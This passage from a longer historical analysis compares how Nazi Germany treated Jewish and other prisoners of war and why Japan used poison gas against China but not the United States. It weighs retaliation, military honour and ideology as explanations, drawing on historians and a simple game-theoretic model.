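Jacques (2020), in *A 'Most Astonishing' Circumstance*, estimates that more than 60,000 American, British and French Jews became prisoners of Germany, and finds that most of them survived. The total is uncertain because it rests mainly on a figure of 55,000 French Jews. Jacques notes that the historian Annette Wieviorka puts the French number at 10,000 to 15,000, which would lower the total by at least 40,000. The American figure is also uncertain. The National WWII Museum gives about 9,000, while Linenberg (2021), in *Jewish Soldiers, Nazi Captors*, estimates about 2,870. Jacques's arithmetic suggests that a figure near 9,000 also includes men who went missing or who died in service outside combat. These disagreements do not concern whether the prisoners survived.

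According to the figures Jacques uses, about 3.5 per cent of all Western prisoners died in German captivity, compared with about 60 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Linenberg puts the Soviet rate at more than 55 per cent. Yad Vashem's *Prisoners Of War*, a summary by Israel's Holocaust memorial centre, gives 3.5 million deaths among about 5.7 million captives, or 61 per cent. Jacques gives no separate rate for Western Jewish prisoners, but she finds that historians generally agree the Germans treated them much like their non-Jewish comrades.

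Capture usually meant death for Jews in the Soviet army. In June 1941 the German high command issued the Commissar Order, which told troops to shoot captured political commissars. The order did not mention Jews, but Reinhard Heydrich added them in July, when he instructed his squads to search the prison camps. Heydrich ran the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the Gestapo and the SS killing squads. In September General Hermann Reinecke, who was responsible for prisoners of war in the high command, told camp commandants to cooperate fully with the squads. Yad Vashem states that the Germans killed all 85,000 Soviet Jewish prisoners, though Linenberg cites the historian Raul Hilberg's figure of 6,000 who returned.

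The fate of Poland's Jewish soldiers depended partly on whether they remained prisoners. The Germans captured between 60,000 and 65,000 of them in 1939. Guards separated them from other Poles, starved them and put them to hard labour, and Yad Vashem counts 25,000 dead by the middle of 1940. The Germans released many others from overcrowded camps during the first winter. These men went into the ghettos as civilians, and the Germans later murdered most of them with their families. Jewish officers stayed in captivity. The armed forces refused demands from other parts of the regime to send them to concentration camps, because the Allies might take reprisals against German prisoners. Linenberg thinks this refusal may have saved the officers' lives, at least for a time.

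### Inside the Western camps

Germany generally followed the 1929 Geneva Convention with Western prisoners. The camps registered each man and reported his name abroad. Inspectors came from the Red Cross and a neutral "protecting power", which was the United States until December 1941 and Switzerland after that.

Jewish prisoners could receive letters and parcels, and the main camps had libraries. But guards hit and kicked some of them and gave them the dirtiest jobs, such as cleaning latrines, and for a time the authorities barred Jewish doctors from treating their compatriots. Some of the hostility came from fellow prisoners. In one camp an influential Frenchman tried to make his Jewish comrades wear a yellow mark, but the German commandant stopped him. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who spent five years as a prisoner, mostly working in a forest with other French Jews, wrote that they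 felt "deferred death sentences" hanging over their work and laughter.

The contrast between how Germany treated Jewish prisoners of war and how it treated other Jews could be grotesque. Richard Altman was a German Jew who had emigrated to Palestine in 1935 and joined the British army. He died in a work accident in Silesia early in 1943, close to the town where he was born and where his parents still lived. Photographs of his grave show a wreath from his parents, with an Iron Cross attached that was probably his father's from the First World War, and a wreath from the German army with a swastika on it.

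The Germans tried to separate Jewish prisoners from the rest. Article 9 of the Convention encouraged captors to keep different races and nationalities apart. Britain and the United States had demanded this clause, with skin colour in mind. In June 1941 the prisoner-of-war office ordered commandants to house French Jews separately within each camp, and in March 1942 it told them to separate all Jewish prisoners "as far as possible". Commandants usually separated Polish, French and Yugoslav Jews. Linenberg found only 11 completed separations of American and British Jews in the whole war, although Germany held American and British prisoners in at least 52 camps, and earlier in as many as 134.

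Sometimes other prisoners prevented the Germans from singling out the Jews. In January 1945 the commandant of a camp near Ziegenhain ordered the Jews among about 1,000 Americans to report. The prisoners' spokesman, Master Sergeant Roddie Edmonds, had all of them line up instead. The commandant threatened him with a pistol, but gave up when Edmonds said, "We are all Jews", and told him he would have to shoot everyone.

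The worst exception began in the same month at another camp, Bad Orb, where the Germans separated the Jewish prisoners from the other Americans. The SS wanted labour for an underground fuel factory at Berga, so the Germans sent 350 Americans there to dig tunnels. The National WWII Museum reports that the Germans chose these men because they suspected them of being Jewish, and that 86 of them died. By Linenberg's account, only about 80 of the 350 were Jews, the others probably went to fill a quota, and no order to select Jews in particular has ever come to light. Anti-Semitism therefore played some part in deciding who went to Berga, but the guards there treated Jews and non-Jews alike.

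### Other men in French uniform

Serving in the French army did not always protect a prisoner. Several thousand Spanish Republicans, refugees from Spain's civil war, fought in the French army in 1940 and were captured. German regulations required camps to treat a prisoner as a member of the army whose uniform he wore. But the prisoner-of-war office let the Gestapo into the camps to find the Spaniards, and the Germans sent between 8,000 and 9,000 of them to concentration camps, where only about 1,500 survived. The Red Cross tried to intervene but got no support from the Spanish government, which had defeated these men in the civil war, or from France's collaborationist Vichy government.

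The Germans also killed about 3,000 of France's West African soldiers on capture in 1940. Linenberg relies here on the historian Raffael Scheck, who found no general order for these massacres but argued that local commanders permitted and even encouraged them. German propaganda had presented African soldiers as bloodthirsty animals. Some West African units had also resisted strongly, and German troops had heard rumours that West Africans mutilated prisoners. About 20,000 West Africans reached the camps, where the Germans at first housed them badly and kept American inspectors away. By some estimates a fifth of these prisoners died. Mistreatment became less common after the first months, though German doctors used some of the prisoners in racial studies and dangerous medical experiments.

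Linenberg faults Scheck for not explaining why propaganda against Jews did not lead to similar massacres of captured Jewish soldiers in the West. The reason may be that German soldiers could see at once that a captive was black, but usually could not see that he was Jewish. Religion came up at registration, when the troops who had just been fighting the man no longer held him and his name was about to go to a neutral government.

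| Prisoners | Who could speak for them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American and British Jews | Their own governments, which held German prisoners | Usually the same treatment as their comrades |
| French Jews | The Vichy government, which was persecuting Jews at home | Usually separate housing, but most survived |
| Polish Jews | A defeated state with Western allies | Many died in captivity, and the Germans murdered most of those they released |
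| Soviet Jews | The Soviet Union, which held German prisoners but had not ratified the Convention | The Germans picked them out and shot them |
| Spanish Republicans in the French army | No government | Concentration camps, with about 1,500 survivors |
| West Africans in the French army | The Vichy government | About 3,000 killed on capture, then harsh conditions that later eased |

Having a state that acknowledged them seems to have helped prisoners. This matters most when comparing Spanish Republicans with French Jews, because both groups had served in the same defeated army and the Nazis saw both as enemies. But acknowledging prisoners did not always give a state influence over how Germany treated them. In September 1941 the German high command proposed moving French Jewish prisoners, or at least the officers, to a separate camp. Georges Scapini, who represented French prisoners in dealings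 with Germany, answered that they should stay with the comrades they had fought beside. The next year the Germans began moving the officers anyway.

### Fear of retaliation

Most historians writing about the Western Jewish prisoners say that Germany feared for its own men in Allied hands. There is good evidence that German officials thought this way. Before the war, the high command warned camp commandants in its manuals that violating the Convention could have serious consequences for captured Germans. In 1941 the prisoner-of-war office repeated the warning about English prisoners in particular. Germany also wanted its soldiers back badly enough to exchange seriously wounded prisoners with Britain in October 1943, while Allied bombers were attacking German cities. The men it returned included 60 Jews from Palestine.

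The explanation works well for American and British Jews but badly for French ones, because France held no German prisoners after its defeat, at least until Free French forces took some later in the war. Germany might have feared that Britain and the United States would retaliate on behalf of their French ally, but in February 1945 General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, told Hitler that both would be "indifferent" if Germany mistreated French, Belgian or Dutch prisoners.

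The threat of retaliation became less believable even for British prisoners. In March 1944 Hitler had 50 recaptured Allied airmen murdered after they escaped from a camp at Sagan, and the Allies did not retaliate against German prisoners. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, concluded that "the English are glad to avoid a fuss over prisoners". Linenberg finds that the treatment of Jewish prisoners did not get worse after this, as it should have if fear of retaliation had been all that protected them.

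The Soviet Union is the opposite case. It held German prisoners and could harm them, yet Germany let Soviet prisoners die by the million. Germany's legal excuse was that the Soviet Union had not ratified the Convention. But under Article 82, the states that had ratified it still had to observe it among themselves when another country in the war had not. Major Hans-Joachim Breyer, a senior official of the prisoner-of-war department, took this to mean that Germany had to apply the Convention to Soviet prisoners. He wrote this to the high command two days after the invasion began, and it rejected his opinion.

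Some of this is compatible with the retaliation account. The Germans expected a quick victory in the east, so they probably did not expect many of their own men to be captives for long. There was also no exchange of prisoners' names and no neutral inspection there, so neither side could easily make its treatment of prisoners conditional on the other's. But Germany began to keep more Soviet prisoners alive in 1942 because it was short of workers, not because it feared retaliation more.

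A bigger problem is that retaliation harms prisoners, not the leaders whose decisions provoke it. The prisoner-of-war office was also responsible for the welfare of captured Germans, so a threat to them was a threat to its own work. Hitler cared much less about them. In 1944 he ordered the mistreatment of Allied prisoners, hoping that the Allies would do the same to Germans and so deter his soldiers from surrendering. General Adolf Westhoff of the prisoner-of-war office testified after the war that he had refused to pass the order on. In the small model, retaliation harms the army that suffers it. A leader who thinks as Hitler did would see it as a gain, and threatening him with more of it would make matters worse.

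### The soldier and his family

While French Jewish prisoners of war lived in camps in Germany, the Germans deported many of their relatives from France and murdered them. A captured French Jewish soldier and his wife belonged to the same hated group and the same defeated country. Neither could retaliate, and France could do little for either. Contempt and powerlessness, as the small model defines them, were therefore nearly equal for the two, but the soldier usually survived, while his wife was often killed.

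Jacques offers two reasons. The armed forces held the prisoners, while the security services dealt with civilians and had no tradition of treating an enemy honourably. The murder of civilians could also be kept fairly secret, whereas a neutral government would find out if a registered prisoner disappeared. Both reasons are convincing and concern institutions. The Vichy government may have added to the difference, since it took part in persecuting Jews at home while Scapini spoke up, however weakly, for Jewish prisoners in German camps.

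This comparison is a problem for all four simple hypotheses set out at the start. Each predicts an atrocity when the victims are both despised and unable to retaliate, and French Jewish prisoners were both. The Germans discriminated against them but generally did not kill them. It seems that rules and routines that already covered a class of people could keep protecting them even after their own side had lost the power to enforce those rules.

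### Honour and the kind of war

Jacques does not think law, morality or usefulness explains why Western Jewish prisoners survived. The regime had no respect for law as such, and the army's conduct in the east shows that it did not generally value human life. The regime also often put race before military advantage. In August 1942, for example, the prisoner-of-war office forbade using prisoners as blood donors because some might be partly Jewish.

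Her own explanation is that German officers saw themselves as members of an honourable profession, and that abusing an enemy they regarded as an equal would have damaged that self-image. In the west they saw the war as a struggle between states that would have to live together afterwards. Hitler told them that the war in the east would be different, and that the communist was never a comrade-in-arms. When Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, objected to the treatment of Soviet prisoners, the chief of the high command, Wilhelm Keitel, wrote that such objections came "from the military concept of chivalrous warfare" and that this war was "the destruction of an ideology".

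Honour of this kind does not require much humanity. In secretly recorded conversations among captured Germans, which Jacques cites, fighter pilots boasted of shooting women and children but thought it shameful to shoot an enemy pilot who had bailed out. On her account, the Jewish prisoner benefited from a rule about how soldiers treat soldiers. His captors might despise him as a Jew, but they wanted his army's respect, so they mostly overlooked that he was Jewish or limited themselves to small humiliations that nobody abroad would notice.

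This explains the difference between east and west better than the fear of retaliation does, because it does not depend on how many Germans the other side held. It also explains the treatment of the French Jews. But the Spanish Republicans wore the same French uniform, and the armed forces still helped the Gestapo remove them from the camps. In October 1942 Hitler ordered his troops to kill captured Allied commandos, and in 1944 the high command supported the lynching of airmen who had been shot down. These were Western servicemen, many of them British or American. Jacques accepts that direct orders could override military honour, but the high command did not always wait for one. It used an article by Goebbels as its guide to the policy on lynching, then proposed extending that policy to airmen already in prison camps.

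### Linenberg's combined account

Linenberg argues that no single cause is enough and that the answer depends on the officials and the stage of the war. He thinks the high command would have obeyed almost any order from Hitler and had largely absorbed Nazi ideas. But many officers in the prisoner-of-war office and the camps were older men, trained before the Nazis came to power. They knew the Convention, were responsible for captured Germans, and believed that an officer should treat a defeated enemy decently.

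Most Nazi institutions competed to guess what Hitler wanted and to do it before he asked. Linenberg finds that the prisoner-of-war office did not do this for Jewish prisoners from outside the Soviet Union. Of the 1,162 orders in its general collections, only eight mentioned Jewish prisoners, and three of those dealt with their general treatment. According to two of its former officers, Heydrich's organization kept asking the office to hand over all the Jewish prisoners, and the office refused. Both men testified after the war and had good reason to make themselves look better. But the prisoners did remain in the prisoner-of-war camps, which supports the main point of their testimony.

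As far as anyone knows, Hitler never ordered the murder of these prisoners. Linenberg is sure that the office would have obeyed such an order before 1945, but he cannot say why Hitler never gave one. Hitler knew that the prisoners existed, and may have been waiting until he had won the war and no longer needed to worry about reprisals.

Both accounts treat soldiers' values as important and accept that orders could override them. They disagree about who held these values and how much the values affected events. Jacques attributes them to the German military in its relations with Western enemies. Linenberg confines their influence mainly to the prisoner-of-war organization, and gives more weight there to fear for German prisoners.

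The evidence favours Linenberg on the first point. The high command's treatment of commandos, airmen and Spaniards is hard to reconcile with a strong sense of honour towards the West. Some camp officers also applied the old standards in the east, where Jacques would not expect it. At Vinnytsia in Ukraine, a commandant refused to hand over Jewish prisoners and began court-martial proceedings against his deputy and two other officers who had intended to hand them over. In Bavaria, Major Karl Meinel, aged 63, refused to give up several hundred Soviet prisoners selected for death. The Gestapo's investigator described him as an old soldier who could not approve of such things. Retaliation does not seem to have been a factor.

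These refusals also show how little an individual's values could achieve without support from superiors. The high command removed Meinel from his post, and the prisoners went to Buchenwald, where the Germans probably murdered them. Christian Streit, a historian of the Soviet prisoners, judged that such officers were a minority. At least one commandant in Ukraine asked a killing squad to come and shoot the Jews in his camp.

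But Linenberg gives too much weight to the lack of an order from Hitler. The Commissar Order did not name Jews either. Heydrich added them on his own authority, and the armed forces went along with it. The clearest example is Reinecke, a committed Nazi who complained that some officers still held ideas "which belonged to the Ice Age". In 1941 he ordered camps to help Heydrich's men find Soviet Jews, yet if Westhoff's testimony is right, he later refused to hand over to them Jewish prisoners from other armies. His opinion of Jews had surely not changed. He had argued that Western prisoners should be treated differently from Soviet ones, so Jacques's distinction between two kinds of war helps explain his refusal in a way that the lack of an order does not.

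It is harder to say how much of that distinction came from honour and how much from fear of retaliation. Camps usually left American and British Jews with their comrades but separated French and Yugoslav Jews from theirs. Fear of retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would a higher regard for the British and American armies, since the Nazis also ranked the British and Americans above the French and the Slavs. Even a strong government did not guarantee prisoners' safety, as Japan's treatment of Western prisoners showed.

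### The last months

In October 1944 the SS took control of the prisoner-of-war office. Its new head, General Gottlob Berger, had belonged to the Nazi party since 1922 and had heard Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, speak openly about exterminating the Jews. In December Berger made it compulsory to separate Jewish prisoners from the others, but he also ordered commandants to treat them like other prisoners from the same army. This suggests that old-army values were not the only thing protecting Jewish prisoners.

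Linenberg attributes this to fear of punishment. Germany was clearly losing, and Berger wanted the victors to remember him as a protector of prisoners. An American tribunal sentenced him to 25 years in prison, but the sentence was later reduced to ten, partly because of what he had done for prisoners of war, and he served about six. But in the same months that Berger was protecting prisoners, SS guards went on murdering concentration camp inmates in very large numbers, although they too could expect the Allies to hold them responsible. Berger, by contrast, had taken over a system that was already keeping its prisoners alive, so he could improve his chances of leniency mostly by leaving it unchanged.

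The historian Simon MacKenzie thinks that a German victory would have doomed the Western Jewish prisoners, and Linenberg agrees. One ominous sign was Germany's treatment of French and Belgian prisoners who had escaped or refused to work. Even when it was desperate for labour, it sent the Jews among them to a special camp, while it put most of the others back to work nearby. Nobody can know what Hitler would have done, but victory would have removed the neutral inspectors, the prospect of a trial and the danger to German prisoners. The Jewish prisoners would then have had to rely on the conscience of elderly camp officers, whom the high command had already shown it could replace.

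## Japan against China and the United States, 1937–1945: poison gas and prisoners

Germany treated captured Jewish soldiers according to the army they had served in, and Japan similarly decided whether to use poison gas according to the enemy it faced. Its army used gas against the Chinese on perhaps 2,000 occasions between 1937 and 1945, but almost never against the Americans, who could have retaliated with far more. Yet about a third of the Americans Japan took prisoner died. The same leaders largely obeyed the ban on gas when fighting a strong enemy but broke the rules protecting prisoners, so the enemy's strength cannot by itself explain what they did.

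### Gas in China

The Japanese army began researching poison gas after Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915, and from 1929 it made mustard gas on a small island in the Inland Sea. War with China began on 7 July 1937, and the first report of Japan using gas came eleven days later. Grunden (2017), in *No Retaliation in Kind*, gives counts of 886 to 2,091 incidents and estimates of 37,000 to 80,000 casualties among soldiers and civilians.

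Most of these incidents involved tear gas and smoke, but the army also used sneezing and vomiting agents and blister agents such as mustard gas. At Ichang in October 1941, Japanese guns fired gas shells at Chinese positions for more than four hours, and aircraft dropped over 300 gas bombs. Of the 1,600 confirmed casualties, 600 died. The Japan Times (2019) described a Japanese unit's own report from Shanxi province in July 1939, which includes orders to use blister shells and sneezing gas.

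The Chinese had no gas to fire back. They had few good masks, which made the weapon more useful to the Japanese. General Shunroku Hata, who commanded in central China, told American interrogators that Chinese soldiers would "break and run" as soon as his men used sneezing gas. A Japanese army training document of 1939 recorded that some Chinese soldiers had suffocated with their noses and mouths pressed into the ground. China's weakness meant that Japan did not have to fear retaliation with gas and had more to gain from attacking, as the weakness of Melos had done in a different way for its attackers.

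Contempt was present too. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's leaders after the war, found that they wanted to punish the Chinese for refusing to accept the superiority of the Japanese race. It also found that they had a strategic purpose, to make the war so savage that the Chinese would stop resisting. The use of gas in China is therefore as hard to interpret as the German war in South West Africa, unless we compare it with what Japan did elsewhere.

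### Separate orders for the Western powers

In its *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946), the American occupation's Office of the Chief Chemical Officer found that Japan's procedure for authorizing poison gas depended on the enemy. The chief of the Army General Staff could authorize its use against the Chinese, probably without asking the Emperor. Most of the officers the Americans questioned said that using gas against the Western powers would have required the Emperor's personal decision, because those powers could retaliate against Japan itself.

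The orders to field commanders followed the same distinction. According to Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), which quotes a history of the period, the Emperor approved the army's use of gas in southern China in July 1940. When the army moved into southern French Indochina a year later, the chief of staff expressly prohibited gas there, presumably because Western nations might retaliate with gas. When Japan later attacked Britain and the United States, the army ordered its commanders not to use gas against them.

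Pressure to change this policy grew as Japan began to lose. General Hideki Tojo, prime minister and war minister until July 1944, said that the General Staff wanted to use gas against the Americans, especially in the Mariana Islands, and that he forbade it. He gave three reasons: Japan's obligations under international law, America's far greater capacity to make gas, and the vulnerability of Japan's crowded cities to air attack. The legal reason is hard to believe, since Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas in war, and Tojo had allowed sneezing gas in China. The other two reasons fit his decisions to allow gas in China and forbid it against the Americans.

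In the summer of 1944 the Japanese army recalled its gas munitions from troops in the field to depots in the rear. It feared that Germany would use gas in desperation and that the Allies would then use it on Japan as well, and also that an isolated Japanese unit might provoke Allied gas attacks. The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer reports that the Japanese were even willing to overlook small, local uses of gas by the Allies to avoid a general gas war.

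The witnesses all had reason to lie, because they feared prosecution, and the army had destroyed most of its records. All of them denied using mustard gas in China. But admitting that they had feared American factories did little to excuse them, and the orders of 1940 and 1941 already show the same caution. Grunden also accepts, in part, a tactical explanation. Japanese troops tended to use gas when attacking over open ground, but in the Pacific they were mostly defending small islands at close quarters. Still, the General Staff probably would not have asked for gas in the Marianas if it had thought gas useless there. The main known breaches of the rule are two uses of toxic smoke on Guadalcanal in January 1943, probably by a few desperate men.

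Fear of retaliation is by far the best explanation for why Japan's leaders did not use gas against Americans. Nothing suggests that they thought more kindly of Americans in 1944 than they had in 1941.

### Roosevelt's warning

In 1942 China asked the United States to threaten Japan on its behalf. Welles recorded in his *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Chinese foreign minister brought him a telegram about gas shells and gas bombs in eastern Chekiang. On 5 June President Franklin Roosevelt issued his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942). He said that if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and answer with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

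Japan used more gas in China in 1942 and 1943, including mustard gas and lewisite, another blister agent. Grunden calls the US threat to retaliate "largely hollow" because the United States did not yet have enough chemical weapons in the Pacific to carry it out on a large scale. Roosevelt repeated the warning in April 1943, and Tojo later said it had strengthened a view he already held. The warning may also have reduced the use of gas in China towards the end of the war. But Japan kept its policy of using tear and sneezing gas there until at least late 1944, and Chinese sources report attacks as late as May 1945.

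The United States never retaliated for any of this, though its declared policy called for it. Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, finds that American conduct at times conflicted with declared policy. In the small model, r includes retaliation by outsiders, so Roosevelt's promise should have raised r for the Chinese. Evidently the Japanese army did not expect the United States to start a gas war for China. General Butler's threat at Dutch Gap had been easier to believe because he carried it out at once.

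### Gas in other wars

Italy's war in Ethiopia is the closest parallel to Japan's in China. Italy invaded in October 1935 and seems to have begun using gas in December, after an Ethiopian offensive had cut some Italian supply lines (Grip and Hart, 2009, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*). Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas in bombs and later sprayed it from onboard tanks. The gas was especially effective because Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and sandals or went barefoot. By a Soviet estimate, chemical weapons caused 15,000 of the 50,000 Ethiopian casualties.

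Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol. Italy argued that the Protocol did not forbid using gas in retaliation for war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of using expanding bullets and attacking noncombatants. Both armies committed atrocities, but the Ethiopians could not do anything to Italy comparable to what Italy was doing to them. The League of Nations might have acted for them, but Britain and France, its strongest members, also wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and the League did not intervene. Italy did not admit using gas until 1996.

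Italy had blister agent available when it fought Britain in North Africa a few years later. British troops captured 96 drums of it, probably mustard gas, near Benghazi. The European powers did not use gas against one another on any significant scale on the battlefields of the Second World War, but Germany used it to murder people in its camps. Schmaltz's chapter in the same volume as Grunden's describes experiments with chemical agents on inmates at Neuengamme. In February 1945 scientists proposed making eight more inmates swallow harmful doses, and remarked that there was no need to consider whether they died.

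The First World War shows that an enemy's ability to retaliate does not always stop a country from using poison gas first. The Hague Conventions had already banned asphyxiating gas when the Germans released about 150 tons of chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, killing 1,000 soldiers by one account and 5,000 according to Doglia (2018). Britain, France and Russia were industrial powers that could also make gas, and they soon did.

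But in April 1915 they had neither gas of their own ready nor proper masks, so Germany could hope to break through before they retaliated. In the small model, an army that expects the next battle to decide the war has a low d and gives little weight to later retaliation. By 1940 the main European armies had masks, which reduced the gain from a surprise attack, and bombers could retaliate against the attacker's cities.

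American policy in 1945 fits the retaliation account less well. After heavy losses at Tarawa in November 1943, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japanese positions. His superiors refused, partly because Hitler might then use it against an Allied landing in France. After Germany's defeat ended that danger, the army chief of staff, George Marshall, proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan, but his proposal was also rejected, on "moral and policy grounds". By then the Japanese had very few aircraft left to deliver gas and almost no shelters against it.

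Grunden attributes much of the American restraint to Roosevelt's moral abhorrence of gas. Roosevelt died in April 1945, so this cannot directly explain the last refusal, though many others shared the feeling. The United States still stockpiled gas for the invasion. It also burned Japanese cities with incendiaries and destroyed two with atomic bombs, so the aversion was to gas in particular and owed little to concern for the Japanese.

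| User and target | Could the target answer with gas? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against the Allies, 1915 | Not at once, but within months | Germany used it, then both sides did |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Extensive use of mustard gas |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Hundreds of attacks, perhaps 2,000 |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | Very rare local use |
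| United States against Japan, summer 1945 | Barely | No use |

### Why American strength did not protect American prisoners

Japan captured more than 140,000 Allied servicemen in the first five months of its war with the Western powers. Vlastos (2021), reviewing Sarah Kovner's *Prisoners of the Empire*, reports that Japan held over 21,000 Americans, of whom 7,200, about a third, died. The book's own summary puts the share at 40 per cent. Less than 2 per cent of Americans held prisoner by Germany died. The British and Canadian death rates under Japan were lower than the American rate, and the Australian rate was slightly higher.

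Nearly 11,000 of these prisoners died at sea, many after Allied forces attacked ships that the Japanese had not marked as carrying prisoners. But about 12,400 of the 61,800 Western prisoners who worked on the Burma–Thailand railway died from disease, hunger and overwork. Chinese captives probably fared worse. Herbert Bix, in *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), reports that Japan acknowledged holding only 56 Chinese prisoners of war when it surrendered.

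Japan's doctrine on surrender had removed much of what could have protected these men. Under the army's field service code of January 1941, soldiers were not to live to suffer the shame of capture. Japan had signed the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners but never ratified it. Its armed forces had advised against ratification in the 1930s, arguing in part that Japanese soldiers did not expect to become prisoners, so the duties would fall only on Japan. In 1942, PBS notes, Japan indicated it would follow the Convention's rules anyway.

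The doctrine weakened reciprocity in two ways. Few Japanese soldiers surrendered, so the Americans held few prisoners. On Iwo Jima they captured only 206 men from a garrison of about 20,000. Japan's leaders also placed so little value on the men who did surrender that threatening to mistreat them would have had little effect. In the small model, this lowers L, the loss from full retaliation. With g = 3 and m = 1, an army without hatred gains a net 2 per period by violating a limit. If L falls from 10 to 1, the most it has to fear is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, so even an enemy able to retaliate fully cannot deter it.

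Retaliation with gas would have fallen on Tokyo and Osaka, which Japan's leaders did want to protect. This explains why they were so careful about using gas against the same enemy whose prisoners they treated so carelessly. A ban on gas was also easier for Tokyo to enforce than a ban on abusing prisoners. The army could lock gas shells in a depot, but it had guards in hundreds of camps. When the vice-minister of war forbade them to strike prisoners in February 1944, the order had little effect. The Confederacy had likewise found it easier to change official policy than its soldiers' conduct in battle.

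### The Russian prisoners of 1904–05

Japan had treated prisoners very differently a generation earlier. It held 71,802 Russians at the end of the Russo-Japanese War, according to Far Outliers' *Japan's POW Policies, 1894–1905* (2018), and generally observed the Hague Convention of 1899. The imperial edict declaring that war, quoted by the Japanese archive centre JACAR, told officials to act "within the limits of the law of nations". Japan paid captured Russian officers according to rank.

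Japan also acknowledged the 1,626 of its own men whom the Russians had captured, and asked through the American government for better conditions in Russian prisons. Each side therefore had prisoners the other cared about. Japan was also eager for the Western powers to see it as a civilized nation, which is diffuse reciprocity in Peeler's sense. This concern with Western opinion had not always protected Asians. In 1894, during an earlier war with China, Japanese troops massacred Chinese soldiers and civilians at Port Arthur.

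The Russians were Europeans, like most of the Western prisoners of 1942, so a fixed Japanese contempt for white people cannot explain the change. *Humanitarianism and the Emperor's Japan* (Checkland, 1994) argues that the state could use the people's reverence for the Emperor to switch humanitarianism on or off. That may exaggerate how quickly a government can change an army. By the 1940s Japanese soldiers had learned to regard surrender as a disgrace for anyone, which gave them a reason to despise prisoners of any race. This was also contempt, but it came from what the prisoners had done, and it applied to Japanese captives too.

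### Disorganization or ideology

Kovner attributes the deaths mainly to disorganization. The army captured far more men than it had expected, spread them over an enormous area, and put poorly trained officers in charge with too little food and medicine. In her view, the government never made abuse a policy, and the cruelty was largely "unwitting". *Japan's World War II POW Policy: Indifference and Irresponsibility* supports part of this account. No single authority had charge of prisoners, and when administrators recommended reforms, the army told them they were infringing on the right of supreme command.

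Vlastos rejects the word "unwitting". The Military Affairs Bureau, which did have authority over prisoners, sent them to be worked to death on the railway and in coal mines, and he counts those orders as policy. He blames an ideology that glorified war and the state. He argues that because this ideology put so little value on Japanese lives, brutality towards enemy prisoners "followed as a matter of course".

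Vlastos's argument is stronger. Shortages can explain why prisoners went hungry, but not the decision to make hungry men work on a railway. Kovner's own evidence from Korea also shows that the army could treat prisoners better when it wanted to. Japan used the camps there to impress Koreans and foreign observers, so it improved the conditions that visitors could see. The camps had heated barracks, adequate food for most of the war, and even baseball, and the Red Cross visited often. But guards still beat prisoners daily.

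### Americans and surrendering Japanese

American soldiers also killed Japanese who were trying to surrender. The historian John Dower describes these killings in *War Without Mercy* (1986), drawing on soldiers' accounts and the diary of the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who visited the Pacific front in 1944 and heard men speak openly of shooting prisoners. Niall Ferguson, in *Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing in an Age of Total War* (2004), cites an American intelligence report that troops would bring prisoners in alive only if promised ice cream and three days' leave. Nobody has a reliable count of the killings.

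Ferguson explains the killing of prisoners partly through what he calls the captor's dilemma, which Dollery and Parsons (2007) set out and criticize in *Niall Ferguson’s Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*. A soldier who accepts a surrender takes the risk that the enemy is bluffing, and someone must then leave the front to guard the prisoner. Shooting the man avoids both problems, but other enemy soldiers learn that surrender is useless and fight harder, which endangers the soldier's whole army. His commanders also want prisoners for information, so their interests differ from his.

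Dollery and Parsons add that island fighting gave the two sides little chance to develop mutual restraint. They use the political scientist Robert Axelrod's account of the First World War, in which units that faced each other for weeks often tacitly agreed not to shoot. In his example, each side gets 3 points per round if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

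Suppose one attack ends the restraint for good. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d), while attacking now is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. Troops who expected to face the same trench tomorrow could meet that condition. American marines who destroyed a garrison and sailed to the next island would never meet those defenders again, so for them d was close to zero. Dollery and Parsons point out that the example is only a rough guide to surrender, because the captor and the man surrendering face different choices.

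Ferguson thinks Allied propaganda encouraging surrender eventually helped end the fighting. Dollery and Parsons doubt this for the Pacific, where such efforts had little success until the Emperor announced Japan's defeat. But the captor's dilemma still explains how killing could lead to more killing. Japanese soldiers who expected the Americans to shoot them if they surrendered had another reason to fight to the death, and each one who did so made the Americans more likely to suspect that the next surrender was a trick.

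### Dower and the hatred that faded

Dower argued that racial hatred on both sides was central to the war's brutality. Americans portrayed the Japanese as apes and vermin, while Japanese propaganda portrayed Americans and British as demons and the Japanese as a uniquely pure people. Each side's atrocities reinforced the other's beliefs about it, and those beliefs made further atrocities easier.

The comparison with Europe gives him some support, since American troops took very large numbers of German prisoners and had no comparable racial hatred of Germans. But the Germans also surrendered far more readily, so the comparison cannot show whether hatred or the captor's dilemma explains the difference. Hatred does help to explain why some men boasted about the killings or took Japanese skulls home as souvenirs, since doing so made nobody safer. Racial hatred probably made soldiers readier to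 shoot, and Japan's refusal to surrender and the kind of fighting made the shooting seem prudent.

Dower also stressed how quickly the hatred faded. Within months of Japan's surrender in August 1945, Americans and Japanese were dealing with each other largely peacefully. He argued that the wartime images were flexible enough to survive in a milder form. Americans who had pictured the Japanese as savage apes could now picture them as pets, children or pupils, and Japanese who had pictured Americans as demons could now see them as protectors. The killing stopped even though much of the American belief in Japanese inferiority remained and the Japanese were disarmed and entirely in American hands. The United States now wanted an orderly and friendly Japan, much as Sparta had wanted an obedient Athens.

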